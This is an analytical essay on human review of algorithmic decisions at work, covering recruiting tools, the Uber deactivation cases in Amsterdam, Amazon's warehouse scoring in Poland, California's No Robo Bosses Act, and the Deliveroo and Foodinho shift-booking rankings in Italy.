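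The JRC's screen was more informative than many commercial products. It gave an explanation for every grade and disclosed that the generic model penalised women, which is roughly what campaigners for transparent software ask for. Participants still did not distinguish between the models. Other designs could have a recruiter record her own judgment before seeing the score, or give her regular reports on how her past choices turned out. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend feedback of this kind, along with guidelines on when to override and a procedure for reviewing overrides. These suggestions are based on the experiment and the interviews and workshops that followed, and they still need testing.

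The argument about workload is the least directly tested, since neither team varied workload. Common sense supports it, because nobody can review 10,000 applications properly in a week. But more time would mainly help recruiters catch errors that are visible in a single application, and would not let them detect a bias that shows only in the totals.

Changing the recommendations had the clearest effect in both experiments. The Americans treated white and non-white candidates about equally when the software did, and the European professionals' preference for women disappeared when they used the fair model. An employer worried about discrimination should therefore test the tool before training its recruiters to resist its recommendations. New York City already requires bias audits of some hiring tools. But an employer must also examine the final choices, because the German professionals still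 preferred Germans when they used a model that ignored nationality.

This suggests that someone with access to all the results should look for patterns and have the authority to withdraw the tool, while recruiters should concentrate on what the software cannot know about each applicant. The employer has to reserve some of the recruiters' time for rejected applicants. It could also voluntarily adopt the first part of Green's proposal by testing whether its recruiters catch known errors before relying on their reviews.

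## Evaluating and dismissing staff

An employer who is about to dismiss somebody can talk to that person, and can usually consult colleagues, supervisors and records too. Someone reviewing a low performance score or a fraud alert can therefore find out what the software missed much more easily than a recruiter who has 10,000 applications and cannot phone every applicant. Reviewers do not always use this advantage, and in the best-known European court case the outcome depended largely on whether anyone had spoken to the workers.

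### Four Uber drivers in Amsterdam

In October 2020 three British drivers and one Portuguese driver sued Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020), the drivers argued that European law required a human to intervene before such an important decision, and Uber replied that humans had intervened.

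Uber told the courts that its software, known as ERAF, applied dozens of rules to flag possible fraud. Specialists on a risk team in Kraków then investigated. Internal protocols told them to examine facts and circumstances beyond the software's information before they confirmed fraud or ruled it out, and they could close an account only if two of them agreed. As described, this is a better review than many companies have.

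According to the law firm De Clercq's summary, the Amsterdam District Court relied on Uber's explanation of the process when it found on 11 March 2021 that there had been meaningful human intervention. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) call this the "Uber deactivation" case to distinguish it from another Uber judgment that month. Other drivers brought the separate claim described in UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

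On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers, holding that Uber had closed their accounts solely by automated means and had breached Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that its team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The two courts heard much the same description of the process. The district court took it as sufficient, whereas the appeal judges wanted to know what the reviewers had done in these drivers' cases. Several things were missing:

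- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions.
- The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to present their side.
- Uber's messages to the three did not say specifically what they had done wrong.
- There were no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had contacted after a temporary block, and whose cases it had then decided on the basis of the conversation.

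The fourth driver lost, and this case best shows what would have changed the result. Uber stated, and nobody disputed, that it had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the interview made it sufficiently plausible to the court that a human had really intervened. Uber's message to this driver had also described the behaviour that led to the deactivation.

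A conversation with each of the others would probably have helped Uber in the same way. Case notes might also have helped, if they recorded what the two employees examined besides the software's report and why they believed the report. Figures on the flags they rejected might have helped too. A team that had cleared 30 of every 100 flagged drivers could hardly be a formality, although it might still not have looked properly at these three. An interview is weaker evidence, since a reviewer who has already made up her mind can still hold one, but it at least gives the driver a chance to mention a closed road or a passenger who changed the destination.

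### What the judgment cost Uber

The appeal court also ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to the three drivers. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch case note, quotes the standard the court applied, which required the company to disclose the factors it considered and their respective weight at an aggregate level. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The judges did not accept this as a reason to withhold everything, because Uber could have given a partial explanation.

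The court interpreted the right to an explanation as limited to solely automated decisions, so the driver who got an interview had no such right. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision even when a person makes it, and he prefers the broader approach that the Austrian data protection authority took in 2020. His objection is strong for staff evaluation, because employees with low scores have an equal need to know how the software arrived at them, whether or not a manager genuinely reviewed them.

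Uber did not comply with the order. In October 2023 the district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* records. The money was for two drivers, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal. Uber again relied on trade secrets and on its human reviewers, the arguments that had failed in April. The penalty was for withholding information, not for the lack of a proper review. The drivers' union ADCU, which supported the case, said workers need the explanation to challenge a dismissal.

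A far larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022 and for failing to inform drivers properly about them. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated on the case. Its notice, *Automated decisions* (2026), lists temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent removals for low customer ratings, and refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The complaint began with 171 French drivers, according to the trade publication PPC Land, which also reports that Uber has appealed. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half the legal maximum.

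Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that blocks for suspected fraud were usually brief. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, also reports Uber's argument that the fine is disproportionate because the company removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year and excludes drivers whom Uber temporarily blocked for suspected fraud.

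The Amsterdam drivers had challenged the final closure of their accounts, while the regulator also objected to the block that came before any investigation. A company could have excellent reviewers for permanent dismissals and still breach the GDPR with the earlier block, because a blocked driver cannot earn anything through the app. A platform can reasonably argue for acting quickly against fraud, since a week-long investigation lets a dishonest driver continue for another week. To block drivers immediately, it would need reviewers on duty who can look at a flag within minutes.

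### A score every week in Amazon's warehouses

Uber's software looked for suspicious events, but other employers score all their workers continuously, so a dismissal results from many small judgments over several months. Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak (2023), in *Automated Processing of Data on Work Performance and Employee Evaluation*, describe such a system in Amazon's Polish warehouses. They know the system well, since both used to work in the Poznań warehouse, one of them from 2018 to 2020. But they are also Amazon's opponents in the dispute over the system, and both represent workers in court for the trade union Workers' Initiative.

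Nearly every task in the warehouse involves scanning a barcode on the product, shelf, container or workstation. The system uses these scans to calculate how many items each person picks, packs, sorts or shelves per hour. It also calculates errors per million opportunities to make one and compares the result with past figures for the department. Each worker receives weekly scores for productivity and quality, both expressed as a percentage of the target.

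| Weekly result | Productivity | Quality | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (either figure is enough) | Below 100% | Below 80% | Feedback on the need to improve; in some cases a recommendation for dismissal |
| Neutral | 100–120% | 80–100% | Nothing |
| Positive | Above 120% | Above 100% | Sometimes praise, though rarely |

The system recommends dismissal after the fourth negative result within a short period. If a worker has already had six negative results in the past year, Amazon can treat the next one as the fourth, even if she met or exceeded her targets in between.

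Every month, Amazon sets the productivity targets at the 10th percentile of workers' results in the previous period, the level that the slowest tenth did not reach. If nothing changes, about a tenth of the workforce will fall short again. If everybody speeds up, more will meet this month's target, but the next one will be higher. The union complained in 2017 that the targets for some tasks had risen by 40 per cent within a year.

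A rule that counts bad weeks can recommend dismissing workers who are no slower than the rest. Suppose that bad weeks were pure luck, and that every worker had a one in ten chance of a negative result in each of 46 working weeks. About one worker in six would get at least seven in a year, enough for a recommendation for dismissal. In reality, slow workers will get negative results more often than fast ones, so a seventh is some evidence of slowness, but it is poor evidence until someone has looked at what happened in those seven weeks.

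How the system combines tasks can also produce strange results. Amazon moves workers between several tasks in a week, sometimes about a dozen, each with its own target. A task counts only if the worker spent at least five hours on it. Suppose a worker picks products for 30 hours at 97 per cent of the target and packs for four hours at 130 per cent. The packing does not count, so she gets 97 per cent and a negative result. If both tasks counted in proportion to the hours worked, she would get about 101 per cent. Workers may not even notice that they have moved to a task with a different target, because the scanner just gives them the next instruction.

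The scans also leave out much of what a good worker does. A worker records no scans while fetching a ladder to reach a high shelf safely, helping a new colleague or replacing a broken scanner. If the system registers no activity for more than three minutes, it counts the gap as "time off task", and the worker may have to explain it at the manager's desk or may receive a warning letter. Workers often learn only the total for the day, which makes it hard to remember what they were doing during each gap.

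On this account, supervisors hand out the printouts after negative results and present the notices of dismissal, but they cannot change the evaluation, and Amazon's national management has no influence on the scoring either. Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak argue that an algorithm could easily do what is left of the manager's job. In their view, Article 22 would cease to apply only if Amazon instructed managers to verify the data and consider contributions that the scans missed. This reading is demanding, but it fits the European regulators' condition that a reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

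Polish courts have disagreed about the system. In 2018 and 2022 the Circuit Court in Poznań found the evaluations objective and fair and upheld two dismissals. In a third case a lower court ruled for the worker in 2019, and the Circuit Court upheld that judgment in 2020, objecting that some employees would always receive a negative result, however conscientiously they had worked. The lower court had found that the recommendation for dismissal depended only on the number of negative results and was therefore entirely automated.

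That finding supports an important part of the union lawyers' description. But it concerns the recommendation, which could have been automated even if someone considered the dismissal itself. None of these courts had to decide that question under Article 22, because the disputes fell under pre-GDPR law. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement either, because the wages at stake were below the 10,000 zlotys required for an appeal to it.

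Under Polish law, an employer who dismisses a worker with notice must give a written reason that is precise, genuine and understandable. A negative evaluation is usually enough, and judges tend to treat the method behind it as secondary. This makes it harder for an employee to show that her score was unfair. She has to challenge data that she cannot check, in a court that may not be very interested in how the employer produced the score.

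### When a manager can correct the score

A study of British call centres in telecommunications and finance gives some idea of what workers gain from a supervisor who can intervene. Researchers writing in Social Europe surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. Of the agents surveyed, 81.3 per cent had their voices recorded constantly. This recording typically includes sentiment analysis, software that tries to detect the emotional quality of a conversation.

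Supervisors used to judge agents by listening to a sample of their calls. Software can analyse every call, which is an advantage because a sample of five that happened to include three furious customers would make an agent look much worse than she is. Some workers reported that their scores had dropped without explanation after the software was introduced. Developers and managers told them that the software assessed only the technical content of a call. The union representatives were not convinced, and many suspected that it might penalise accents or disadvantage neurodiverse staff.

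The representatives said that these measures could affect the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 per cent. An agent could therefore lose a substantial part of their bonus because of an unexplained score.

In some of the call centres, an agent can ask a manager to review a call with a negative score, but in others this is difficult. Where workers could challenge scores more easily and managers could correct them, feelings about the software appeared less negative. The researchers consider the ability to correct mistakes a key factor in whether workers see evaluation and pay as fair.

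This evidence is about perceptions. The researchers did not measure how many scores managers changed or whether the changes were right. A workplace that lets agents appeal may also treat them better in other ways. Many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked, so some corrections may have been based on little more than sympathy for the agent.

Even so, call scores are well suited to review on request. Suppose a manager has 12 agents who each take 1,000 calls a month, and the software marks 5 per cent of them as poor. At six minutes a call, she would need 60 hours to listen to all 600. If each agent could contest five calls a month, she would need at most six. The agents know which calls went badly because the customer was angry about a bill, and the manager can check the recording. Correcting a score is also easy compared with reinstating someone after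 a dismissal. But the manager has to do it before the employer calculates the bonus and before low scores add up to a disciplinary case.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) regulates the later stage, when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and its rules apply to most private and public employers in the state from 1 July 2027. The law covers computational processes that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the output assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. That probably includes simple ranking spreadsheets, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

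According to National Law Review, an employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the output, a person must corroborate the decision. That person can use the data the system used to produce the output, or other relevant information such as evaluations, personnel files and examples of the employee's work. The employer must then tell the employee that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed and corroborated the decision. The employee may ask for a description of the data the system used.

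Much will depend on the word "primarily", because the corroboration and notice requirements do not apply to an employer who gives the software less weight than that. If a manager receives a recommendation to dismiss someone, reads the personnel file for five minutes and agrees, she can claim that she relied mainly on the file. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in SCHUFA and looked at how lenders behaved when a score was too low. Californian authorities could similarly ask how often managers dismissed someone the software had not flagged, and how often they kept someone it had. If both almost never happened, the company would struggle to show that the software was a minor factor.

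Gig workers are among the people most exposed to automated dismissal, and their legal protection depends on where they work. Bajgiran, a Harvard law student writing on the OnLabor blog, describes drivers for Amazon's delivery app Flex who reportedly lost their accounts after poor selfies, rainy days or locked gates. They had ten days to appeal, but complained that only a bot answered. In the European Union, the Platform Work Directive protects such drivers most strongly, while in California they have less protection than an office worker with a permanent contract.

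Enforcement is also limited. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors are mainly responsible for it, and an employee cannot sue for lost wages or emotional distress. She can bring an action on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act, with civil penalties of $500 per violation and possibly punitive damages, court orders and legal costs. An employer that dismissed 100 people without corroboration might owe $50,000 in these penalties. If each proper review took an hour of a reviewer's time at $50, the reviews would have cost $5,000. The penalty could therefore still deter an employer who expects to pay it more than one time in ten, but it would not compensate employees for lost pay.

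### Corroboration with the same data

The law's most doubtful feature is that it lets a reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that produced it. A reviewer at an Amazon warehouse, for example, could open the scan log, confirm that the worker reached 97 per cent of the target and approve the dismissal. The log doesn't record the ladder or the new colleague, so she would find no reason to disagree however long she studied it.

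In a court filing against Meta, current and former staff allege that the company used data such as keystrokes and use of AI tools to select people for redundancy, and that this disadvantaged employees on maternity or disability leave, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. The plaintiffs have yet to prove this. If they are right, a reviewer who only rechecked the activity data would have confirmed that these employees typed very little, but might not have learned that they had been on leave.

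A reviewer who goes back to the data might discover that the system had attributed a colleague's error to the worker, that a scanner had lost two hours of work, or that the four hours of excellent packing had disappeared from the average. She might also find that the worker's bad weeks all involved the same heavy products. A reviewer who sees only the final percentage would miss these mistakes and distortions. The Californian rule is therefore better than approving a bare score, but it fails when the records are accurate and the explanation is not in them.

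The verb "corroborate" adds to the problem, because corroborating a decision means finding support for it, and an employer with several months of detailed data on someone can usually find some. A reviewer who had to decide whether the dismissal was justified would also look for evidence against it. National Law Review lists no duty to hear the employee before the decision, so the employee, who is most likely to have such evidence, may learn about the software only from the notice.

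Careful employers can do more than the law requires, because it allows reviewers to use other relevant information as well as the system's data. The law would have required reviewers to use both if it had said "and" instead of "or" between the two. This would be a burden in simple cases, such as when a time clock and a camera both show that an employee left four hours early. But even then, a phone call might reveal that her child had fallen ill and a supervisor had given her permission to leave.

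### The employers' case and the unions' case

Critics often underrate employers' argument that these systems at least apply the same standard to everyone. A supervisor who judges people by impression may favour her friends, remember recent work better than earlier work, and punish someone for an accent as readily as software does. Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak quote this view from a 2017 article by American legal scholars but reject it. Two of the three Amazon cases in Poland ended with a court finding the measurement fair.

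Employers also object to the burden of broad rules. In an OECD survey cited by ITPro, 90 per cent of American managers said their firm had at least one of these tools, compared with 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan. If every tool required a notice, workers would soon stop reading the notices. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", and SB 947 no longer contains a general duty to tell workers that such a system affects them. Uber also raised the concern in Amsterdam that fully explaining fraud detection would teach people how to cheat.

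The Californian unions supported SB 947, and Lorena Gonzalez, who leads their federation, presented it as an example for other states. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, pointed to workplace software that had led to mistaken dismissals. The unions' underlying argument is that a worker cannot defend herself against a standard she does not know and data she cannot check. Amazon workers in Poland, for example, do not know their combined weekly target in advance. British union representatives said that employers often consulted them only after deciding to adopt the software, too late to influence its effect on pay or discipline.

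Managers share some of these worries. Two-thirds of those in the OECD survey were concerned about the effect on workers, particularly about who is accountable for a wrong decision. Employers can keep a common measure, and even keep some fraud rules secret, while still letting a supervisor hear the worker and correct the result. The remaining disagreement is over whether a supervisor's correction makes the evaluation fairer or brings back the favouritism the measure was supposed to remove. The answer probably depends on whether she has to write down her reasons, which would let somebody else compare them across workers.

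### What a reviewer of a low score needs to see

Bajgiran proposes that a reviewer should "look behind" the data and ask whether it contains bias and whether the cause was outside the worker's control. To do that for a low score, she needs more on her screen than the score and a button:

- *The raw events.* She needs the individual scans, trips or calls, with times, and the rule that turned them into a score. A daily total of 40 minutes off task tells her very little. Ten gaps of four minutes suggest trips to fetch equipment, while a single gap of 40 minutes could be a broken scanner or a long lunch.
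- *The context.* This includes sick leave and other absences, equipment faults, changes of task, training duties and adjustments for a disability. Most employers already have this information, but it is often in another system or in a supervisor's memory. The reviewer should not have to search her email for it.
- *The worker's account.* The interview made the difference for Uber's fourth driver. Polish employers must already hear an employee before they impose a disciplinary penalty. When a system adds up weekly results, the worker should be able to attach a comment in the week concerned, since hardly anyone will remember in November why the scanner showed a gap in June.
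- *Comparable cases.* The reviewer needs the results of people who did the same task on the same shift with similar products. If 40 out of 50 packers missed the target on Tuesday, the conveyor belt is a better suspect than any of them. She also needs to know what the company did about other workers with similar records, including the ones it kept.

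## Assigning shifts to seasonal workers

A seasonal worker can lose most of her income without being dismissed. If the warehouse operator's software gives her 12 hours a week instead of 35, she still has a contract, and nobody has to write her a letter or hear her side. It is also hard to say when anyone made the decision, because her hours are mostly determined before a manager sees the rota.

### From forecast to rota

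Scheduling software usually starts with a forecast of demand, such as the number of parcels the warehouse will pack each day, and converts it into a staffing target. If the forecast for Saturday is 12,000 parcels and a packer handles 100 an hour, each packer covers 800 in an eight-hour shift, so the target is 15 packers. The software then applies the constraints that the rota has to satisfy: workers' availability, legal rest periods, contract hours, and skills such as a forklift licence.

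Finally, an optimiser or a ranking fills the places. An optimiser treats every possible pairing of a worker and a shift as a yes-or-no choice, and searches for the combination with the lowest total that satisfies the constraints. The total includes wages and the penalties somebody has set for outcomes such as an unfilled hour, a fourth night in a row or a refused request for a day off. If the penalty is 50 points for an unfilled hour and 5 for a refused request, the software will refuse up to nine requests to avoid leaving one hour unfilled. With a ranking, workers choose their own shifts in order of their scores, best first.

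People can intervene at each of these steps. In Workday's scheduling software, for example, users can apply multipliers to a forecast to account for seasonal changes or specific events before they press the button that turns it into a staffing plan.

| Step | What a person can change | What an error does to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Raise or lower it for a festival, a storm or a late harvest | Work disappears, or too few people have to do it |
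| Staffing target | The assumed pace of work and the labour budget | Everyone on the shift has to hurry |
| Constraints | Wrong entries for availability, skills or contract hours | The software passes over someone who could have worked |
| Weights or ranking | What counts, how much it counts, and individual scores | The same people get the worst shifts every week |
| Finished rota | Individual shifts | A correction for one worker takes a shift from another |

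A manager who checks only the finished rota will miss the most important errors. Suppose the forecast overlooks a sales promotion, so the rota has 15 packers for a Saturday when 16,000 parcels will arrive, enough work for 20. All 15 places are filled and everyone has had enough rest, so the manager finds nothing to object to. On Saturday, each packer has a third more work than planned, and five people who wanted a shift are at home.

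A reviewer also can't see an unfair ranking from the rota because it lists only the people who will work. If 40 workers asked for those 15 places, the reviewer needs to check how the 25 missing from the rota were treated, who are like the applicants a recruiter never sees.

The law also treats the steps differently. A parcel forecast may cost five people a day's pay, but Article 22 of the GDPR hardly applies to it because it does not evaluate anyone. A system that evaluates workers by ranking their reliability will be high-risk under the AI Act if it meets the act's definition of AI.

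### Deliveroo's three booking times

The best-documented worker rankings come from food delivery in Italy. Riders book shifts from a shared calendar, as a large pool of seasonal staff might, though they are not necessarily seasonal workers.

Every Monday until November 2020, Deliveroo's Italian riders could book sessions for the following week. According to Tribunale di Bologna (2021), an order by Judge Chiara Zompì dated 31 December 2020, the best-ranked 15 per cent of riders could open the calendar at 11:00 and the next 25 per cent at 15:00. The remaining 60 per cent had to wait until 17:00 and choose from what was left.

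Two figures, calculated over 14 days of work, determined a rider's rank. Her reliability figure fell if she neither cancelled a booked session nor logged in within 15 minutes of its start. She could log in only from inside the delivery zone. Her participation figure depended on how often she was available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday.

A rider who had been in all three groups told the court that he could book as many as 40 hours a week in the first, between 13 and 17 in the second, and one or two, or sometimes none, in the third. The unions had called him as a witness and he was describing only his own experience, but Deliveroo's witness agreed that the first group had more choice. The rider also said that late cancellations in July had cut his reliability from 86 to 81 per cent and moved him from the second group to the third. On his figures, the move reduced the hours he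 could book by at least 11 a week.

Three local unions brought the case under anti-discrimination law. They objected that the software ignored the reason for an absence, so a rider who was on strike, ill or looking after a sick child lost points just like one who had overslept. Deliveroo replied that a rider could log in and then refuse every order. The judge pointed out that a striker would have to turn up at work to do this, and a sick rider would have to leave home. Deliveroo also argued that booking was optional because riders could log in without it whenever a place was free, but the unions' witness said he had never found a free place.

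Deliveroo took the reason for an absence into account in some cases. Its own witness explained that staff corrected the figures when an accident had kept a rider from working consecutive shifts or when the platform had crashed, using a special program to simulate the missing attendance. Internal procedures allowed no other exceptions. The judge took this as proof that Deliveroo could have made corrections for strikers and sick riders and had deliberately chosen not to. She found that the booking system was indirectly discriminatory because an apparently neutral rule put these riders at a particular disadvantage.

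Deliveroo's staff had a working tool for correcting a rider's figures, but they could use it for only two reasons and had no discretion to disagree with the software on any other grounds. Hiring more reviewers under the same procedure would not have kept a rider with flu out of the 17:00 group.

The order does not require human review. Deliveroo had abandoned the staggered booking times on 2 November 2020, eight weeks before the decision, so the judge could no longer order it to stop using them. She ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision on its website and platform, publish an extract in a national newspaper, and pay the unions €50,000. Riders who had lost hours did not get them back or receive any money from this case. According to JD Supra, the data protection authority separately fined Deliveroo €2.5 million after finding that it had not been transparent enough about how its algorithms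 assigned orders and handled shift bookings.

The headline of Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) calls the discriminatory algorithm Frank, but Deliveroo told the court that Frank assigned orders to riders and had nothing to do with the booking ranking. A rider can have plenty of booked hours but few orders, so a reviewer who wants to know why someone's earnings fell has to look at both the ranking and the order assignments.

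### What went into Foodinho's score

Foodinho, which runs the delivery platform Glovo in Italy, used a more complicated score. Inspectors from the Italian data protection authority, Garante Privacy, visited the company in July 2019, and the authority's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) describes their findings. Foodinho used past orders and the number of riders who failed to turn up or refused orders to estimate how many riders it would need in each one-hour slot. It then opened that many places in the weekly calendar. Riders with higher scores saw the calendar earlier.

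Garante Privacy recorded in its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) that, by the time of a further inspection in early 2023, the company had changed the factors and varied their weights from city to city.

| What counted towards the score | 2019 | 2023, in Florence |
|---|---|---|
| Working at busy times | 35% | 17% |
| Checking in on time and accepting orders | 35% | – |
| Customers' ratings | 15% | 33% |
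| Number of orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Ratings from shops and restaurants | 5% | – |
| Missed bookings | – | 5% |

The newer score compared riders with others in the same city. The software stretched each city's range of values to run from 0 to 5, so somebody was always at the bottom, as in Amazon's warehouses. If the lowest value in the city was 4 and the highest was 5, a rider with 4.2, apparently a good result, would get a score of 1.

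The heavy weight on deliveries could also keep a rider's score low. Imagine two riders who each deliver three orders an hour. One gets eight hours of work a day and the other gets two. Over the 28 days on the platform that the score covered, the first delivers 672 orders and the second 168. The second is just as fast, but her much lower score gives her fewer opportunities to work, which keeps her deliveries low. A reviewer who checked only whether the software had counted the 168 orders correctly would find no mistake.

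### What the authority ordered

In the first case, Foodinho argued that its decisions were not solely automated because its staff had set the parameters. The authority rejected this because an algorithm always needs parameters, and setting them does not involve a person in the decision about any particular rider. The ICO later took the view that designing a system does not involve a person in its individual decisions either.

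The company also said that staff could correct a score if a rider complained about a negative review. But ratings from customers and businesses made up only 20 per cent of the score in 2019, so the other 80 per cent would have remained automatic even if staff had investigated every complaint. Foodinho's parent company in Spain controlled the separate algorithm that assigned orders, and the Italian company could adjust some local settings but not the algorithm itself.

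Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, accepted that automation was necessary for the contract with riders, so Foodinho had to let them contest decisions and ask for human intervention. The authority found no evidence that Foodinho had set up channels for this or that riders knew they had these rights. In June 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million and gave it 60 days to introduce them. It also told Foodinho to check regularly that its algorithms' results were correct. The authority's English summary, *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, notes that the company had disclosed only part of how the algorithms worked.

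The second investigation followed the death of a rider in a road accident in Florence in October 2022. An employee had manually disabled his account so that nobody else could use it, but the system then automatically sent the account a deactivation notice. Foodinho said this was an error and that it had no standard message for such cases.

Foodinho submitted an expert's report to show that people handled deactivations. The authority examined the database query behind the report and found that the expert had selected only records containing an operator's email address, so the sample could not include any account that the system had deactivated by itself.

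Foodinho also told the authority that it had not known its software was giving riders a fixed rating, which it removed in January 2024. The authority considered this gross negligence. Reviewers at Foodinho could not have corrected a rating that the company did not know about.

In November 2024 the authority concluded that the score, the assignment of orders, account blocks and some disconnections involved automated decisions without the required safeguards. It noted that Foodinho had not significantly changed how it handled riders' data since 2021. The fine rose to €5 million, and the company again had 60 days to provide human intervention. This time the authority specified that operators had to be adequately trained and able to ignore the algorithm's output where appropriate, so that they would not rely on it automatically.

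Both decisions mainly require review on request, and neither requires a person to approve each ranking before the calendar opens. That is understandable for a company with 36,545 active riders, but it means someone has to complain first. Riders could see how many negative ratings they had but not which customers or orders they came from, so they could dispute them only in general terms.

Reviewing individual cases would not have fixed the score itself, because a reviewer could have corrected every wrong entry and still applied the same formula. In November 2023 a court in Palermo held that three components of the score were discriminatory: the number of deliveries, work at busy times and missed bookings. With the Florence weights, these three made up 67 per cent of the score.

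### Managers who edit schedules

Managers in shops, hotels and warehouses often have more freedom than Foodinho's operators, because their software lets them change the forecast or the rota. Researchers have begun to examine these changes. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) considers forecasting and scheduling decisions together. Apaolaza, Gallino and Kwon use data on 280 million shifts at 20 retailers to study what makes scheduling "responsible", in a 2025 working paper cited in *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*.

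Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that people adjust an algorithm's forecasts less as the algorithm improves, which suggests that they notice the improvement. They also react more strongly to poor forecasts from an AI system than from a traditional model. John Aloysius, whom the college interviewed, attributes this to higher expectations of AI. These findings are about demand planning, so they do not show how managers treat workers on a rota, but they are a reason not to assume that a falling override rate means reviewers are careless.

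Forecasts are unusually good for learning when to trust software. On Saturday evening the manager knows whether 12,000 or 16,000 parcels arrived, and she can remember this the next time the forecast looks low. She gets almost no such feedback on a ranking. If a worker gets no shifts because the software put him in the last group, nobody finds out whether he would have come to work on time. After years of using both, a manager may be good at correcting forecasts but have learned almost nothing about the ranking.

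An override can also make a schedule less fair. If the manager moves a friend from a Sunday night to a Tuesday morning, someone else has to work on Sunday night. In a log of changes, this looks the same as moving a worker who has no bus home on Sundays. To find out whether overrides help, an employer has to record the reason for each one and check who got the unwanted shifts. It should also separate changes to the forecast, which can create work for everyone, from changes to the rota, which mostly redistribute it.

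There appears to be no study of how managers override schedules for seasonal workers specifically. The Italian cases concern a platform's rules rather than a supervisor who meets the workers every morning, so they don't fill this gap. The claims below about seasonal work are therefore mostly inferred from how the systems operate.

### Short contracts and thin records

A seasonal worker has little work history on which to base a score. Suppose every worker has a 5 per cent chance of missing any given shift for reasons outside her control. After 14 shifts, about half of them will have missed at least one. A ranking by attendance would put the other half first, even though all of them are equally reliable. An employer could wait for more data on a permanent employee, but in a six-week contract with five shifts a week, 14 shifts is nearly half the season.

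Longer records create a different problem, because a bad first week can affect a seasonal worker's score until almost the end of her contract. Foodinho's newer score covered the last 28 days on which a rider had used the platform, although recent days counted for more. A six-week contract has only 30 working days. The worker might have had trouble finding the site in her first week, or nobody might have told her how to check in. A supervisor would normally make allowances for a beginner, and an employer can program a similar allowance by leaving the first week out of the score.

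In 2019, Foodinho gave new riders a default score and calculated an individual one only after 50 orders. It also kept some places in each slot outside the priority system, so that riders with low scores could book them too. The authority was not persuaded that this changed much, because Foodinho had not said how many places it reserved. Reserving places is still a good idea for a seasonal employer. If half of the shifts were open to everybody on equal terms, a wrong score would do less damage while the worker waited for a review.

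An employer can also drop the ranking. Deliveroo did this in November 2020 and gave all riders access to the calendar under the same conditions. Having no scores costs much less than reviewing them and correcting the wrong ones. But a calendar that opens to everyone at once favours people who are free at that moment and have a good internet connection. Seasonal workers on an early shift could miss it every week. Rotating who chooses first would avoid this, but it would treat workers who often fail to turn up the same as everybody else.

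If three of 15 packers don't appear on the busiest Saturday of the year, the other 12 have to pack a quarter more parcels each, and they may reasonably want the employer to consider attendance when it assigns shifts. But it is hard to tell careless absences from justified ones. When a worker was ill, the record only needs to show the reviewer that the absence was justified. Leaving out the diagnosis keeps sensitive health data out of the scheduling system.

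Some seasonal workers live in housing that the employer provides or have a visa that ties them to the job. They risk more than next year's invitation by complaining, because losing the job could also mean losing their home or their right to stay in the country. An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right, and an employer that reviews scores only on request will hear least from workers who depend on it for housing or a visa.

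### When the reply comes too late

Even a worker who complains immediately may gain little, because the Platform Work Directive allows two weeks for a reply. That is fairly quick for someone with a permanent job, but it is a third of a six-week contract.

The loss is likely to be larger in practice, because workers can't complain about a low rank until they have one. For example, a worker expects 35 hours a week, or 210 in total, and books each Monday for the following week, as Deliveroo's riders did. She is ill on the Thursday and Friday of her first week. On the Monday of week 2, she is in the last group and can book only 10 hours for week 3. She complains the same day, but a week later she again gets only 10 hours, for week 4.

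The employer agrees with her on the Monday of week 4, exactly two weeks after the complaint. If the answer comes in the morning, before the calendar opens, she can book normally for week 5 and has lost 50 hours. If it comes in the afternoon, the good shifts for week 5 are also gone and she has lost 75 hours, more than a third of her contract. Although the reviewer was right and met the deadline, the correction helps her only in the final week.

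Official proceedings take far longer. The unions sued Deliveroo in December 2019 and won a year later, when the booking system was no longer in use. Foodinho was inspected in July 2019, and the first order followed in June 2021. These decisions can improve conditions for later workers but cannot restore lost shifts.

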